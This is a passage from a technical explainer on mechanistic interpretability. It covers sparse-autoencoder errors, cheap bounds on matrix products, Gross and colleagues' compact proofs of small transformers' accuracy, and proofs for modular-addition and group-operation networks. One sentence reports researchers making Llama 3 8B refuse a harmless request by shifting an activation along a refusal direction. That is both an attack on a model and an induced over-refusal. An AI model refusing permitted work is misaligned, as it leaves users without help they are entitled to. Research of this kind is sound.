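Random noise can be a misleading substitute for the errors in an explanation. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them and, separately, with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token predictions much more than the random points did, as *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes.

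Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but found that it depended heavily on the choice of noise. Gurnee's noise was spread evenly over all directions, whereas real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Noise with the same covariance as real activations generally changed the predictions by about as much as the reconstruction errors did, though the match was close at layer 6 and varied considerably at other layers. Evenly spread noise had changed the predictions unusually little, which is also a reason for caution about the Gaussian noise in the VGG-19 experiment.

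They also tested autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions. When they exaggerated these autoencoders' errors, the predictions changed little until the perturbation reached a length of about 50, and then the effect rose steeply. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82. So even if such errors have small effects at their normal size, they could have large effects if several combine.

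Reconstruction errors also follow patterns. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector, and more than 90% of its norm, from the original activation. Larger autoencoders make large errors on mostly the same passages of text as smaller ones. These patterns make it risky to assume that errors are independent, and even a weak correlation matters when there are many errors. If each pair of the 100 errors of size 0.01 has a correlation of 0.1, the typical total rises from 0.1 to 0.33.

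### Finding the worst direction

The measurements show that the bounds are loose for the inputs and perturbations that researchers tried. Some other input or combination of errors could still come much closer to the bound, and random trials are unlikely to find it. In the example with 12 random matrices, if d is 1,000, the product stretches vectors along some line by a factor of about 5.8, but a random vector has less than a 10^−50 chance of lying within 60° of that line. An optimization method that repeatedly multiplies a vector by the product and its transpose can find, in a modest number of steps, a vector that the product stretches almost that much.

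Trained networks also have damaging directions, which adversarial examples exploit in image classifiers. Finlayson and colleagues made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse a harmless request by moving the activation at one token position across a plateau boundary, in a direction associated with refusal.

Multiplying the 12 matrices and computing the norm of the product removes part of the slack without assuming that anything is random. This lowers the bound from 4,096 to 5.8, and the new bound still holds for every vector. No worst-case bound on the product can be lower than 5.8, because the product stretches some vector by that much, even though it barely changes the length of a typical vector.

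## Bounding a product of matrices without multiplying it out

Multiplying matrices together before measuring them removes much of the slack in the bound, but it takes more computation, and a compact proof has to use as little as possible. Gross and colleagues studied this trade-off in a transformer small enough that they could also compute the exact answer and check each low-compute bound against it.

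Gross and colleagues trained 151 models that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head, no MLP blocks and no normalization, and it represents every number as a vector with 32 entries. The head gives larger numbers higher scores, then copies the number it attends to most. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for the model they examined most closely.

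### The attention scores and their leftover term

The model gives its answer at the last position, so the scores that matter are the ones the last number (the query) gives to each of the four numbers. The order of the numbers barely affects these scores. Ignoring it, a table with 64 rows and 64 columns holds every score the head can give, with a row for each query and a column for each number it might read. The table is a product of four matrices,

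S = X Q Kᵀ Yᵀ,

where X and Y turn numbers into vectors and Q and K hold the head's learned weights. X and Y are 64 × 32, and Q and K are 32 × 32.

A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by their singular values. A rank-one piece is a column vector times a row vector, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. For S, the first singular value is about 7,440 and the second is just under 15, so the first piece makes up nearly all of the explanation of the scores. Its entries are almost the same for every query and rise by about 6.9 each time the number being read goes up by 1. The leftover term adds small amounts to these scores, with no obvious pattern, which slightly shifts the head's attention among the four numbers.

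To isolate that term without computing S, Gross and colleagues split each of the four factors. They split X into three parts: a rank-one part along the direction that all queries share, the largest rank-one piece of what remains, and noise. They split Y the same way, starting from the direction that encodes a number's size. They split Q and K each into one rank-one piece plus noise. Expanding the product gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 terms.

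Of these, 35 contain at least one rank-one factor. A product with a rank-one factor has rank at most one, and computing it takes only multiplications of a vector by a matrix, so a proof can compute all 35 exactly. They include every cross term between an explained part and the noise. Only the product of the four noise matrices, R, still needs a bound. It is a structureless error, meaning it has no known pattern that a proof could use.

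The attention softmax depends only on differences between scores in the same row, so adding 5 to every score in a row changes nothing. The number to bound is therefore the largest difference between two entries in any one row of R. Its true value is 1.85, about a quarter of the 6.9 gap between neighboring numbers.

In *40*, a podcast interview with Jason Gross, Filan (2025) raises the objection that multiplying four matrices takes much less compute than running the model on every input. Gross agrees that this is true even for large networks. But when a nonlinear function sits between the matrices, there is no single product to compute. The prover then has to consider all the ways the nonlinearities might combine, which ends up taking as much compute as running the network on every input. The attention scores are a useful practice case because the exact answer is available.

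### The max row-diff trick

The best cheap bound that Gross and colleagues found comes from a short inequality. Suppose R = AB, and let a be one row of A. Let D_k be the spread of row k of B, which is its largest entry minus its smallest. For any two columns i and j,

(aB)_i − (aB)_j = sum over k of a_k (B_ki − B_kj) ≤ sum over k of |a_k| D_k.

The inequality holds because B_ki − B_kj always lies between −D_k and D_k. The largest right-hand side over all rows of A is a bound for the whole product.

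For example, let A have rows (2, −1) and (1, −1), and let B have rows (3, 1) and (2, 0). Both rows of B have a spread of 2, so the bound is 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6 for the first row of A and 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4 for the second, or 6 overall. The actual product has rows (4, 2) and (1, 1), and the largest difference within a row is only 2. The first entry is larger in both rows of B, so the minus signs in A make the differences cancel at least partly. The bound doesn't account for this because it uses only the absolute values of A's entries. If both −1s were 1s, the product would have rows (8, 2) and (5, 1), and the bound of 6 would be exact.

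With more than two columns, the bound has a second source of slack, because the spread for each k can come from a different pair of columns, while an actual difference compares the same two columns for every k.

The trick works on a product of two matrices and R is a product of four, so some of them have to be multiplied together first. There are three ways to group four matrices into two without changing their order. Gross and colleagues try all three and keep the best bound, which is 7.94. Removing the two largest rank-one pieces from each of the four matrices beforehand lowers it to 5.67.

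They also tried a refinement that subtracts the average row of A, handles its contribution exactly, and applies the trick to the deviations. This would help if the rows had much in common, but the results were 8.05 and 5.66, almost the same as before. The average row of R has length only 0.025, so there was hardly any shared behavior left to subtract.

Another option is to apply the inequality repeatedly, which avoids multiplying any matrices together. The calculation starts with the spreads of the last matrix's rows, combines them using the absolute values of the entries in the matrix before it, and continues back to the first matrix. It reads each entry of the four matrices once, but the bound rises to 97.

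### How the bounds compare

Norms also give bounds. Applying R to the vector with 1 in place i, −1 in place j and 0 elsewhere subtracts column j of R from column i. This vector has length √2, so two entries in the same row of R can differ by at most √2 times the spectral norm of R. Replacing the norm of R with the product of its four factors' norms gives a looser bound.

In the table, v is the number of possible tokens (64) and d is the length of the vectors (32). The last column shows each bound divided by 6.9, which expresses it as a gap between two of the model's input numbers.

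| Method | Largest difference in a row | Cost grows as | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out R (exact) | 1.85 | v²d | 0.3 |
| Max row-diff, more structure removed | 5.67 | vd² | 0.8 |
| Max row-diff | 7.94 | vd² | 1.2 |
| √2 × spectral norm of R | 10.7 | vd² | 1.6 |
| √2 × product of four spectral norms | 43 | vd² | 6 |
| Recursive max row-diff | 97 | vd | 14 |
| √2 × product of four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | vd | 396 |

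At this size the computation is trivial, since v²d is only about 131,000. For a model with 50,000 tokens and vectors of length 1,000, v²d would be 2.5 trillion, vd² 50 billion and vd 50 million.

A bound of 5.67 is less than one typical step, so a proof can usually show that the head scores a number above the next smaller one. With a bound of 97, a proof can show that the head scores the larger of two numbers higher only if they are about 15 or more apart. The bound of 2,732 is vacuous because no two numbers in the task differ by more than 63. Gross and colleagues use several of these bounds in guarantees of the model's accuracy, and looser bounds make those guarantees weaker.

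### What each method throws away

The spectral norm of R, about 7.6, is accurate. The bound of 10.7 is loose because it uses that norm to limit differences within a single row. The norm limits the length of the difference between two columns, which combines all 64 rows, so the bound has to allow for the whole difference falling in one row. It also allows for the comparison vector pointing in the direction that R stretches most.

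Multiplying the spectral norms also discards the alignment between neighboring matrices. The four norms are roughly 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, so their product is about 30, four times the norm of R. The SeqLip method recovers some alignment in ordinary networks, but it would probably tighten the bound only a little here. Its correction is largest when each matrix has one singular value far above the rest, as *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) explains. Gross and colleagues have already removed the dominant pieces, and what remains resembles random matrices, whose largest singular values are close together.

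Frobenius norms discard even more information, since they reduce each matrix to its total size. A matrix of noise spreads that size over about 30 directions, but the bound has to assume that it is all in one direction, and that these directions line up through all four matrices. Most of the looseness comes from taking the norm of each matrix before multiplying. The Frobenius norm of the multiplied-out R is only about 12, which would give a bound of 17.

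The max row-diff trick keeps more detail because it multiplies some of the matrices exactly and drops signs only in the last sum. Each sum here has about 32 terms. Random terms partly cancel, so dropping the signs inflates a sum of that length by a factor of roughly 4.5. The max row-diff bound of 7.94 is 4.3 times the true value, which is close to that estimate. The recursive version drops the signs in three successive sums, and its bound of 97 is 52 times the true value.

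Gross and colleagues describe the successful bound as a small piece of understanding. After they remove the leading components, any two numbers have similar entries in each coordinate of the residual stream, so the last matrix has small spreads. They have no comparable account of how the first three matrices combine, and must multiply those out to get a good bound.

The same pattern holds across all 151 models. The true value averages 1.99 and varies by about a third between models (a standard deviation of 0.68). The bound from four spectral norms averages 46.8 and varies by only 9%, and the bound from Frobenius norms averages 2,670 and varies by 5%. So these products are also a poor way to tell which models have larger leftovers.

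### The leftover is larger than random noise

The four noise matrices seem to contain some unexplained structure, even though their entries are close to normally distributed. Gross and colleagues tested this by replacing the entries with random draws from the same distributions and multiplying the matrices out. Over 100 trials, the largest difference within a row was 1.31 ± 0.13, about four standard deviations below the trained model's 1.85.

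Some structure must therefore remain in how the entries are arranged. A histogram of the entries would not show it. Shuffling a matrix's entries does not change its Frobenius norm, so the bound of 2,732 would be the same for the shuffled matrices. Assuming that the leftover was pure noise would give an estimate about 30% too low. In slides for a talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross asks whether we even want an explanation of small noise, but here an explanation would at least account for why the value is higher than pure noise would give.

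The excess appears in R as larger entries, positive and negative, where the query and the number being read are both large. Gross and colleagues conjecture that this comes from the training data. When the largest of the four numbers is high, the runner-up tends to be further below it, so an error in the scores is less likely to change the answer and training would do less to remove it. The average gap to the runner-up is about 15 for a maximum of 60 and about 2 for a maximum of 8.

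The conjecture is plausible, but about half of all sequences have a maximum of 54 or more, so the training data also contains far more examples with large numbers. Training a model on data with the same gaps at every size would help separate the effect of the gaps from the effect of having more examples.

### Sampling the product or changing the network

Filan suggests computing a random selection of the entries of R and inferring the size of the rest. Gross thinks this is promising but has not worked out the details, such as how to combine samples for different paths through a network that share some matrices. Sampling is well suited to estimating the average size of an entry, but less so to estimating the largest difference in a row, which may depend on two unusual entries. If we sample 50 of the 4,096 entries, we have about a 99% chance of missing any particular one.

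Changing the network is another option. *Compact Proofs* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) lists fine-tuning among possible fixes for noise, alongside sampling and heuristic arguments. In the interview with Filan, Gross mentions projects that try to fine-tune networks until the noise is small enough for a proof to work despite it.

Gross expects this to be harder when the noise in one circuit is useful to another, because then training cannot simply remove it. The network's vectors would instead need a structure that lets a short calculation bound their overlap. Random vectors usually overlap very little, but confirming this for a particular set means checking every pair. Gross says a substantially faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

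## Proving a small transformer's accuracy from a partial explanation

Gross and colleagues bounded the leftover term in the attention scores as one step in a larger proof. They wanted to prove a lower bound on how often each of their 151 models picks the largest of four numbers, using much less compute than running the model on every input.

### A program and a theorem

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program C that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The second is a theorem about C, proved on paper, that holds for any weights whatsoever:

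C(weights) ≤ the model's average accuracy over all inputs.

Running C on a trained model therefore gives a lower bound on that model's accuracy. Researchers design C around their explanation of the model, but the bound holds even if the explanation is wrong. In that case, C tends to return a low number.

Strictly, the full proof consists of the theorem and a record of every step that C takes on the model. The record is far longer than the theorem, so C's running time serves as the measure of the proof's length, and a proof is compact if C runs quickly. This measure excludes the time that researchers spend studying the model or searching for a good program.

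Running the model on some of the inputs and counting the rest as errors gives a lower bound on its accuracy without an explanation. Running it on half of the inputs can prove an accuracy of up to 50%, and running it on a tenth can prove up to 10%. An explanation helps if it gives a higher bound for the same compute.

In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Filan asks whether the aim is to prove things about networks or to grade explanations of them. Gross answers that the project began with the proofs and turned to grading explanations because proofs about networks are so hard to get. The two components of the grade are the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound.

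The theorem is about exact real numbers, but computers round. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to handle the rounding error but leave that work for later.

### The most harmful ablation

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation" because it assigns the unexplained parts of the model the values that hurt performance most. If the model would still answer correctly with those values, it must answer correctly with the real ones.

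The program sorts the inputs into groups and checks one artificial worst case for each group, because finding the worst values separately for each input would save no computation. This case can combine the worst features of several inputs, so it may not match any real one. The whole group counts as correct if the model passes the check and as wrong if it fails, even if the model gets every input in the group right.

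An attention head outputs a weighted average. If a proof allows any weights, the worst case puts all the weight on the most misleading item. In this task, the head would then ignore the largest number, so the lower bound on accuracy is 0%. A useful proof needs some facts about which weights the head can produce.

### How the models find the largest number

Three tables nearly determine the model's scores for the 64 possible answers. The first holds the attention scores. The second shows how attending to each number changes the score of each answer, and the third shows how the last number affects the answers through the residual stream, without passing through the head. The order of the numbers also has a small effect. Removing its effect on attention barely changes the average accuracy, from 99.92% to 99.93%.

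Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets, relative to each of the others, by about 3.4. The largest number gets about 53% of the attention if the other three are all one below it, and about 80% if they are all two below.

Attending to a number raises that number's score about 22 points above the average competing answer. This copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only about 1 in 7,000 random sequences has no larger number. The entries in the direct path's table are much smaller, about 2.5 on average.

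By a rough calculation, when the other three numbers are one below the largest, the largest leads by about (0.53 − 0.47) × 22, or 1.5 points, and the direct path might reverse that. When they are two below, the lead is about 13 points. A proof that overestimates the errors will therefore fail first on sequences whose other numbers are close to the largest.

### From 17 million sequences to a few thousand cases

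The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. It makes no worst-case assumptions, so it gives the exact accuracy, which averages 0.9992 across the 151 models. It takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) arithmetic operations.

The cubic proof, so called because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, uses a property of the softmax. In the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, for example, 50 is the largest number and 30 is the last. Any wrong answer's score minus the right answer's score lies between the values of that difference on two simpler sequences, 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. If the model gets both of those right, it must also get the original right. So the program only has to check sequences made of the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number.

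The program also assumes that the first three numbers come in the least favorable order. It takes the worst direct effect of position separately, even if that effect belongs to a different order. This leaves about 180,000 cases.

Each case that passes covers many sequences. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 30, and the model passes for 45 of the 50 possible values of the third number. The 50 can be in any of the first three places, and each of the other two can hold any of those 45 values, which proves 3 × 45² = 6,075 of the 7,500 sequences of this kind. The average bound over all sequences is 0.953 and takes 2^25 operations, enough to check about four sequences by brute force.

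This large saving requires very little understanding of the model. Gross told Filan that the proof uses only the insight that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single number. It doesn't use the fact that attention rises steadily with a number's size.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. The program chooses a gap and groups together all numbers at least that far below the largest. It then assumes that the largest number gets the least attention it could get alongside any number in the group, that the rest of the attention goes to the number with the most misleading effect on the answer, and that the direct path does as much harm as possible. These worst cases can come from different numbers. This approach leaves only about 6,300 combinations to check.

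The program counts a sequence as wrong if its runner-up falls inside the gap. If it needed a gap of 6 everywhere, it could prove the model correct on at most 72% of sequences, even if the model got the rest right. The required gap varies by case, and the average accuracy bound is 0.702, which takes 2^21 operations to compute.

### The mean+diff trick

Much of that 0.702 depends on a way to avoid assuming two incompatible worst cases at once. Suppose a program needs the smallest value of f(x,y) + g(y,z) but can only afford to look at two variables at a time. Let the values be:

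| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f when x = 1 | 10 | 0 |
| f when x = 2 | 12 | 0 |
| g when z = 1 | −10 | 0 |
| g when z = 2 | −9 | 1 |

The true minimum of f + g is 0, which occurs at y = 1 (10 − 10) and at y = 2 (0 + 0). Minimizing f and g separately gives 0 + (−10) = −10, but no single y gives this total because f reaches its minimum at y = 2 and g at y = 1.

The mean+diff trick first averages f over x, which gives 11 for y = 1 and 0 for y = 2. Adding these averages to g gives 1 and 2 for y = 1, and 0 and 1 for y = 2, so the smallest sum is 0. For each y, f falls at most 1 below its average, so the bound is 0 − 1 = −1. This is much closer to the true minimum, and computing it doesn't require considering all three variables together.

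The bound is valid for any f and g, but tight only if f varies little with x. In the model, x can be the last number, y a possible answer and z the largest number. The direct path favors larger answers by similar amounts whatever the last number is, so its average over last numbers captures most of its effect. The program can combine that average with the copying table and account for the small deviations separately. Without the trick, the average bound drops from 0.702 to 0.349, with about the same number of operations.

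### Accuracy and cost

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies in all, most of them variants of the sub-cubic proof. The main results, averaged over the 151 models, are:

| Proof | What it pessimizes over | Accuracy bound | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 0.9992 | 2^47 |
| Cubic | Order of the numbers | 0.953 | 2^25 |
| Sub-cubic | Also which smaller numbers appear | 0.702 | 2^21 |
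| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | Also inconsistent worst cases | 0.349 | 2^21 |
| Most compact variant | Also how errors combine in attention and the direct path | 0.283 | 2^21 |
| Norm bound alone for the direct path | Also the direction of the direct path's error | 0.000003 | 2^21 |

The last bound amounts to about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million. These are probably among the 64 sequences that repeat one number four times, such as 40, 40, 40, 40, where attention cannot go to the wrong number.

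The last four rows have nearly the same operation count because every proof still multiplies out the copying table. The most compact variant avoids multiplying out the other two tables, which would save many operations in a model with a large vocabulary if the copying table did not have to be multiplied out too. Gross and colleagues found no bound for the copying table that takes little computation. They connect this to a gap in their explanation, since they do not know how the model copies 64 different numbers through vectors with only 32 entries.

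The strategies also work on longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, the cubic proof gives an average accuracy bound of 88.4% in under two minutes, and the sub-cubic proof gives 56.1%. Brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took, so the models' actual accuracy, about 99.5%, is estimated by sampling.

### Whether better explanations give better bounds

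If proofs can be used to grade explanations, a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound at the same proof length. Gross and colleagues tested this on proof strategies that replace the table of attention scores with its largest rank-one piece. The accuracy of this explanation varies across the 151 models, and the researchers measured it by the ratio of the table's first singular value to its second, which averages about 620.

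Models with higher ratios tended to get tighter bounds. The trend was clearest for a strategy based on singular value decomposition, where the ratio accounted for 41% of the variance in the bound between models (R² = 0.41). On the fitted line, the bound is about 5 percentage points higher at a ratio of 750 than at 500. For models trained on longer sequences or a larger vocabulary, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

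This is moderate evidence. It comes from the strategy with the strongest relationship, and part of that relationship may be arithmetic, since a larger second singular value directly increases the leftover to be bounded. Most of the variation between models has some other source.

Gross and colleagues also measured how much of the model each proof leaves unexplained. Their measure, unexplained dimensionality, is the number of values that the program has to compute case by case because no explanation predicts them. Brute force needs a score for each of 64 answers on each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs only the entries of the three main tables and two small position tables, about 2¹⁴ in total. The sub-cubic proofs need 2¹² or 2¹³.

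Shorter proofs generally have lower counts, but nearly all of the drop comes between brute force and the cubic proof. Among the sub-cubic proofs, some with a count of 2^12 take more operations than others with 2^13. The measure also depends on which parts the researchers treat as black boxes, so it describes a proof strategy more than it describes the model.

When all the strategies are pooled, the relationship between understanding and tightness reverses, and the proofs that use the most understanding have the worst bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Researchers use more of their explanation when they want a shorter proof, and a shorter proof has to discard more detail. A weak bound from a very short proof therefore doesn't mean that its explanation is worse than the one behind a longer proof.

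### How small errors compound

The rank-one explanation of the attention scores is very accurate, but the accuracy that can be proved from it depends on how tightly the proof bounds the small leftover term. Proofs that multiply some of the leftover matrices together before bounding them still give an average accuracy bound of 0.675, not far below 0.702.

Proofs that never multiply the matrices together have to rely on the much looser recursive bound. They can only prove the model correct on sequences in which every number either equals the largest or is at least 15 below it. About 37% of sequences meet this condition, which is roughly consistent with the average accuracy bound of 0.316 for these proofs.

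This proof has to allow for structureless errors compounding from one matrix to the next, which Gross and colleagues consider a key obstacle to compact proofs. All these proofs cover the same model behavior and use the same explanation, and they differ only in how much compute is available to check what the explanation leaves out.

### What a failed bound means

Gross and colleagues offer two interpretations of weak bounds. The first is that a weak bound reflects incomplete understanding of the network. They write that the challenges in finding proofs "are in fact challenges in understanding networks", and they expect bounds to improve as interpretability does. The second is that some noise has no short explanation. They speculate that there is often no brief, readable reason why approximation errors don't build up across layers, and they cite Hänni and colleagues' finding that even randomly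 initialized networks can correct errors.

Gross leans toward the first interpretation in his interview with Filan. He calls the search for reasonably short proofs "understanding-complete", meaning that anyone who finds one must have understood the network. He says that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, he found something he had not understood. In a network for modular addition, for example, he could not explain why the errors averaged out as well as they did.

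He also argues that an explanation of how a person grows would have to both describe the processes of growth and show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, including poisons that are lethal in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers mostly study the structure that is present in a network and rarely try to show that harmful structure is absent. Filan replies that neuroscientists don't seem to work that way either, since they report finding a brain area with a certain function without proving that nothing else can influence it.

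The strongest evidence for the second interpretation comes from random matrices. If the leftover matrices were pure noise, there would be no mechanism left to discover, but a bound that assumes the worst alignment would still be far above the true value. Gross says the remaining task in explaining the largest-of-four models may be to identify which coincidences among random numbers keep the noise from growing. In a later project, he planned to set aside the part of the proof that carries error bounds through the network. He called that part uninteresting and said it was a matter of the difference between the worst case and the random case.

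The disagreement is partly about the word "understanding". Gross distinguishes explaining how a task can be done from explaining why a particular network does it that way. A researcher could have the first explanation without the second, and a proof needs both. By that definition, not knowing why the noise stays small is a gap in understanding. But there may not always be an explanation for it that is shorter than multiplying out the matrices.

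A vacuous bound alone therefore can't show whether the explanation missed a mechanism or the method for bounding the leftover was too pessimistic. Using more compute on the leftover helps to distinguish these cases. If the bound rises substantially, as it does here from 0.316 to 0.675, the explanation had captured most of what matters and the faster method was too pessimistic. If the bound stays low even when the leftover is computed exactly, the problem is more likely in the explanation or another part of the proof. With nonlinear layers between the matrices, though, this check soon requires a lot of compute.

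Nobody has calculated the best possible bound for a given proof length, even for this task. If a proof can use only enough compute to run the model once, Gross thinks the best one available may be to show that the model gets one input right. He would therefore compare explanations with the best possible proof, which is a fairer standard than the model's true accuracy.

### Proof as a standard for interpretability

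Proof is attractive because it is hard to game. Gross gives the example of using a language model to label every neuron in another model. It is hard to judge how far to trust the labels, whereas anyone can check a proof and measure its length and bound. He expects this to matter more if AI systems start producing explanations in bulk and developers optimize them for a high grade.

Gross says current interpretability is "horrible" by that standard. He imagines that a proof about a large model could treat two capitalizations of the same word as one case, but that most explanations more complicated than this would make the bound useless. He thinks researchers who want certainty that a network will never do something are nowhere close, but that those who want to discover meaningful structure are doing decently well.

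Grading explanations by proof may also reward the wrong work. Gross says that essentially all of the computation in these proofs goes into error terms rather than the idealized account of how the model solves its task. Two explanations with equally good central ideas could therefore get very different grades because one network's noise is easier to bound. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs did not produce qualitatively new insights about the models.

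Filan objects that average accuracy is the wrong target when the concern is rare disasters. Gross answers that the proofs already divide the inputs into cases, so a researcher can give dangerous cases more weight without changing the proof strategy, though the bound may get much worse. In the largest-of-four task, a bound of 0.702 leaves about 30% of sequences without any guarantee, and someone who could choose the inputs could pick only sequences from that 30%.

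It is also hard to state what a safety proof should prove. Gross thinks a rough substitute may be enough, such as a second model judging every output safe, provided the proof is short enough to show how the first model produces those outputs. People could then study that mechanism and look for differences between outputs that seem safe and outputs that are safe. Filan says this makes him more pessimistic, because a compact proof would be so powerful that he doubts anyone will get one. Gross agrees that the pessimism is warranted.

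He does not expect compact proofs about deployed models unless developers retrain the models to make them easier to explain. For high-stakes uses, he would usually have an AI write ordinary software and then prove properties of it, because the software is smaller, takes less compute to run and is easier to reason about than the model that wrote it.

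## Proofs for networks that learn modular addition and group operations

The largest-of-four models have no MLP block, so apart from the softmax, the proofs about them deal only with products of matrices. Two later projects, both coauthored by Gross, prove bounds for small networks in which a ReLU layer performs the main computation.

A neuron in a ReLU layer adds up its inputs before applying ReLU. If the network reads two numbers a and b, the neuron outputs ReLU(u(a) + v(b)). Without the ReLU, one list of values for a and another for b would describe the neuron completely, for a total of 118 entries if each number has 59 possible values. The ReLU makes the effect of a depend on b, so the simplest description has a separate entry for each of the 59² = 3,481 pairs. Adding layers makes this worse, because matrices with ReLUs between them can't be multiplied into a single matrix.

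### Addition on a circle

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 59. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The attention weights are fixed and equal, so the network averages the two numbers' vectors. It then passes the average through 512 ReLU neurons.

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had already described most of the method that a similar network uses. The network places the inputs a and b on a circle at angles ka and kb, where k is a multiple of 2π/p and p is the modulus. It combines the two angles, then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(k(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is correct. The network uses several values of k, called frequencies. The paper did not explain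 how the ReLU neurons combine the angles.

In the networks that Yip and colleagues studied, averaging two points on the circle gives a point at the angle k(a+b)/2, or directly opposite, so the neurons have to double the angle. Most neurons work mainly with one frequency. Neuron i has an input phase φ_i, which shifts the angle it responds to, and an output phase that is almost exactly 2φ_i. Apart from a factor that is the same for all neurons of that frequency, it adds

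w_i ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ_i)] cos(kc + 2φ_i)

to the score of answer c. The phases are spread around the whole circle, so the sum over neurons resembles the usual way of estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with w_i as its width and the rest of the expression as its height. With more and more neurons, the sum would approach an integral with an exact value:

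∫ from −π to π of ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a+b−c)).

To see why, let θ = φ + k(a+b)/2. As φ goes once around the circle, so does θ, and the integral is the same wherever θ starts. The integrand becomes ReLU[cos θ] cos(2θ − k(a+b−c)). Expanding the second cosine gives a sine part, which integrates to zero because its values at θ and −θ cancel, and a cosine part, which integrates to cos(k(a+b−c)) times the integral of ReLU[cos θ] cos 2θ. This last integral is 2/3 for every a, b and c, so one calculation replaces thousands of cases. Gross tells Filan that the argument works as long as this number is positive, and that it hardly depends on which nonlinear function the network uses.

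### Bounding the integration error

The real network has a limited number of rectangles, so its sum differs from the integral. To bound the difference, Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 half is linear, so separate tables for a and b describe it exactly. For the other half, the curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so at a distance t from φ_i the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2t. Over a rectangle of width w centered on φ_i, the error adds up to at most w²/2.

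Summing these limits over all neurons, and adding an allowance for output phases that are not exactly 2φ_i, gives a single bound that holds for every a, b and c. The time needed to compute this bound grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, here 512 + 59. By contrast, running the layer on all 3,481 pairs takes hundreds of millions of multiplications. For the whole layer, Yip and colleagues aimed for an amount of computation proportional to the number of parameters plus the number of inputs, rather than their product.

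These are the results for the four frequencies of the model they examined most closely, as percentages of the integral's average size:

| Frequency | Measured error | Proved bound | Error from guessing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% | 100% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% | 100% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% | 100% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% | 100% |

Guessing 0 for the integral gives a 100% error and takes no understanding of the network, so a bound of 100% or more would be vacuous. The proved bounds are below 100% but more than ten times the measured error. They add up the absolute values of the errors, which ignores that an overestimate in one place partly cancels an underestimate next to it. Yip and colleagues do not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

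The bounds also depend on splitting the ReLU. Applying the same method to the whole ReLU gave a bound of 0.55 for frequency 12, worse than the 0.42 from guessing 0. The bounds for the other three frequencies were only 5% to 19% better than guessing 0.

They trained 151 models. In 100 of them, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Those 100 models had 358 frequencies in total. The measured errors were small for 82% of these frequencies, with a median bound of 47% of the guess-0 error.

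These results don't prove how often a model adds correctly, because the bound covers only the integration step and omits several smaller terms, including biases and the path around the neurons. Some of what it omits helps the network. The common factor set aside earlier is |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, which is close to 0 when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so the integral alone would barely distinguish the right answer in those cases. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which strengthens the right answer in those cases. A formula without the factor accounts for 98% of the variance in the model's scores, compared with 86% for a formula with it.

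### Three accounts of how a network combines shuffles

A group is a set whose members can be combined, and where any combination can be undone. The numbers 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59. The six shuffles of three cards form another, but the order of shuffles matters, unlike the order of addition. Swapping the first two cards and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, while doing the swaps in the other order gives CAB.

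Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks on the 120 shuffles of five cards. Each network has one layer of 128 ReLU neurons. It takes two shuffles x and y, one of 14,400 possible pairs, and is trained to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Two earlier papers had explained such networks in different ways.

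In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix. If we put three cards at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each shuffle rotates or reflects the triangle, and a 2 × 2 matrix can represent that movement. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. They proposed that the ReLU neurons do this multiplication, but did not explain how.

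Stander and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to different conclusions. They found that each neuron responds almost identically to all shuffles in the same class, called a coset. One class might contain every shuffle that moves the second card to the fourth place. A neuron's two inputs cancel if the combined shuffle is in its class. Otherwise the neuron switches on and favors answers outside the class.

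Wu and colleagues found that the matrices move a small set of vectors among themselves, just as the triangle's rotations and reflections move its corners. For five cards, the simplest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors b and b′. Apart from a scale factor, these neurons together give answer z the score

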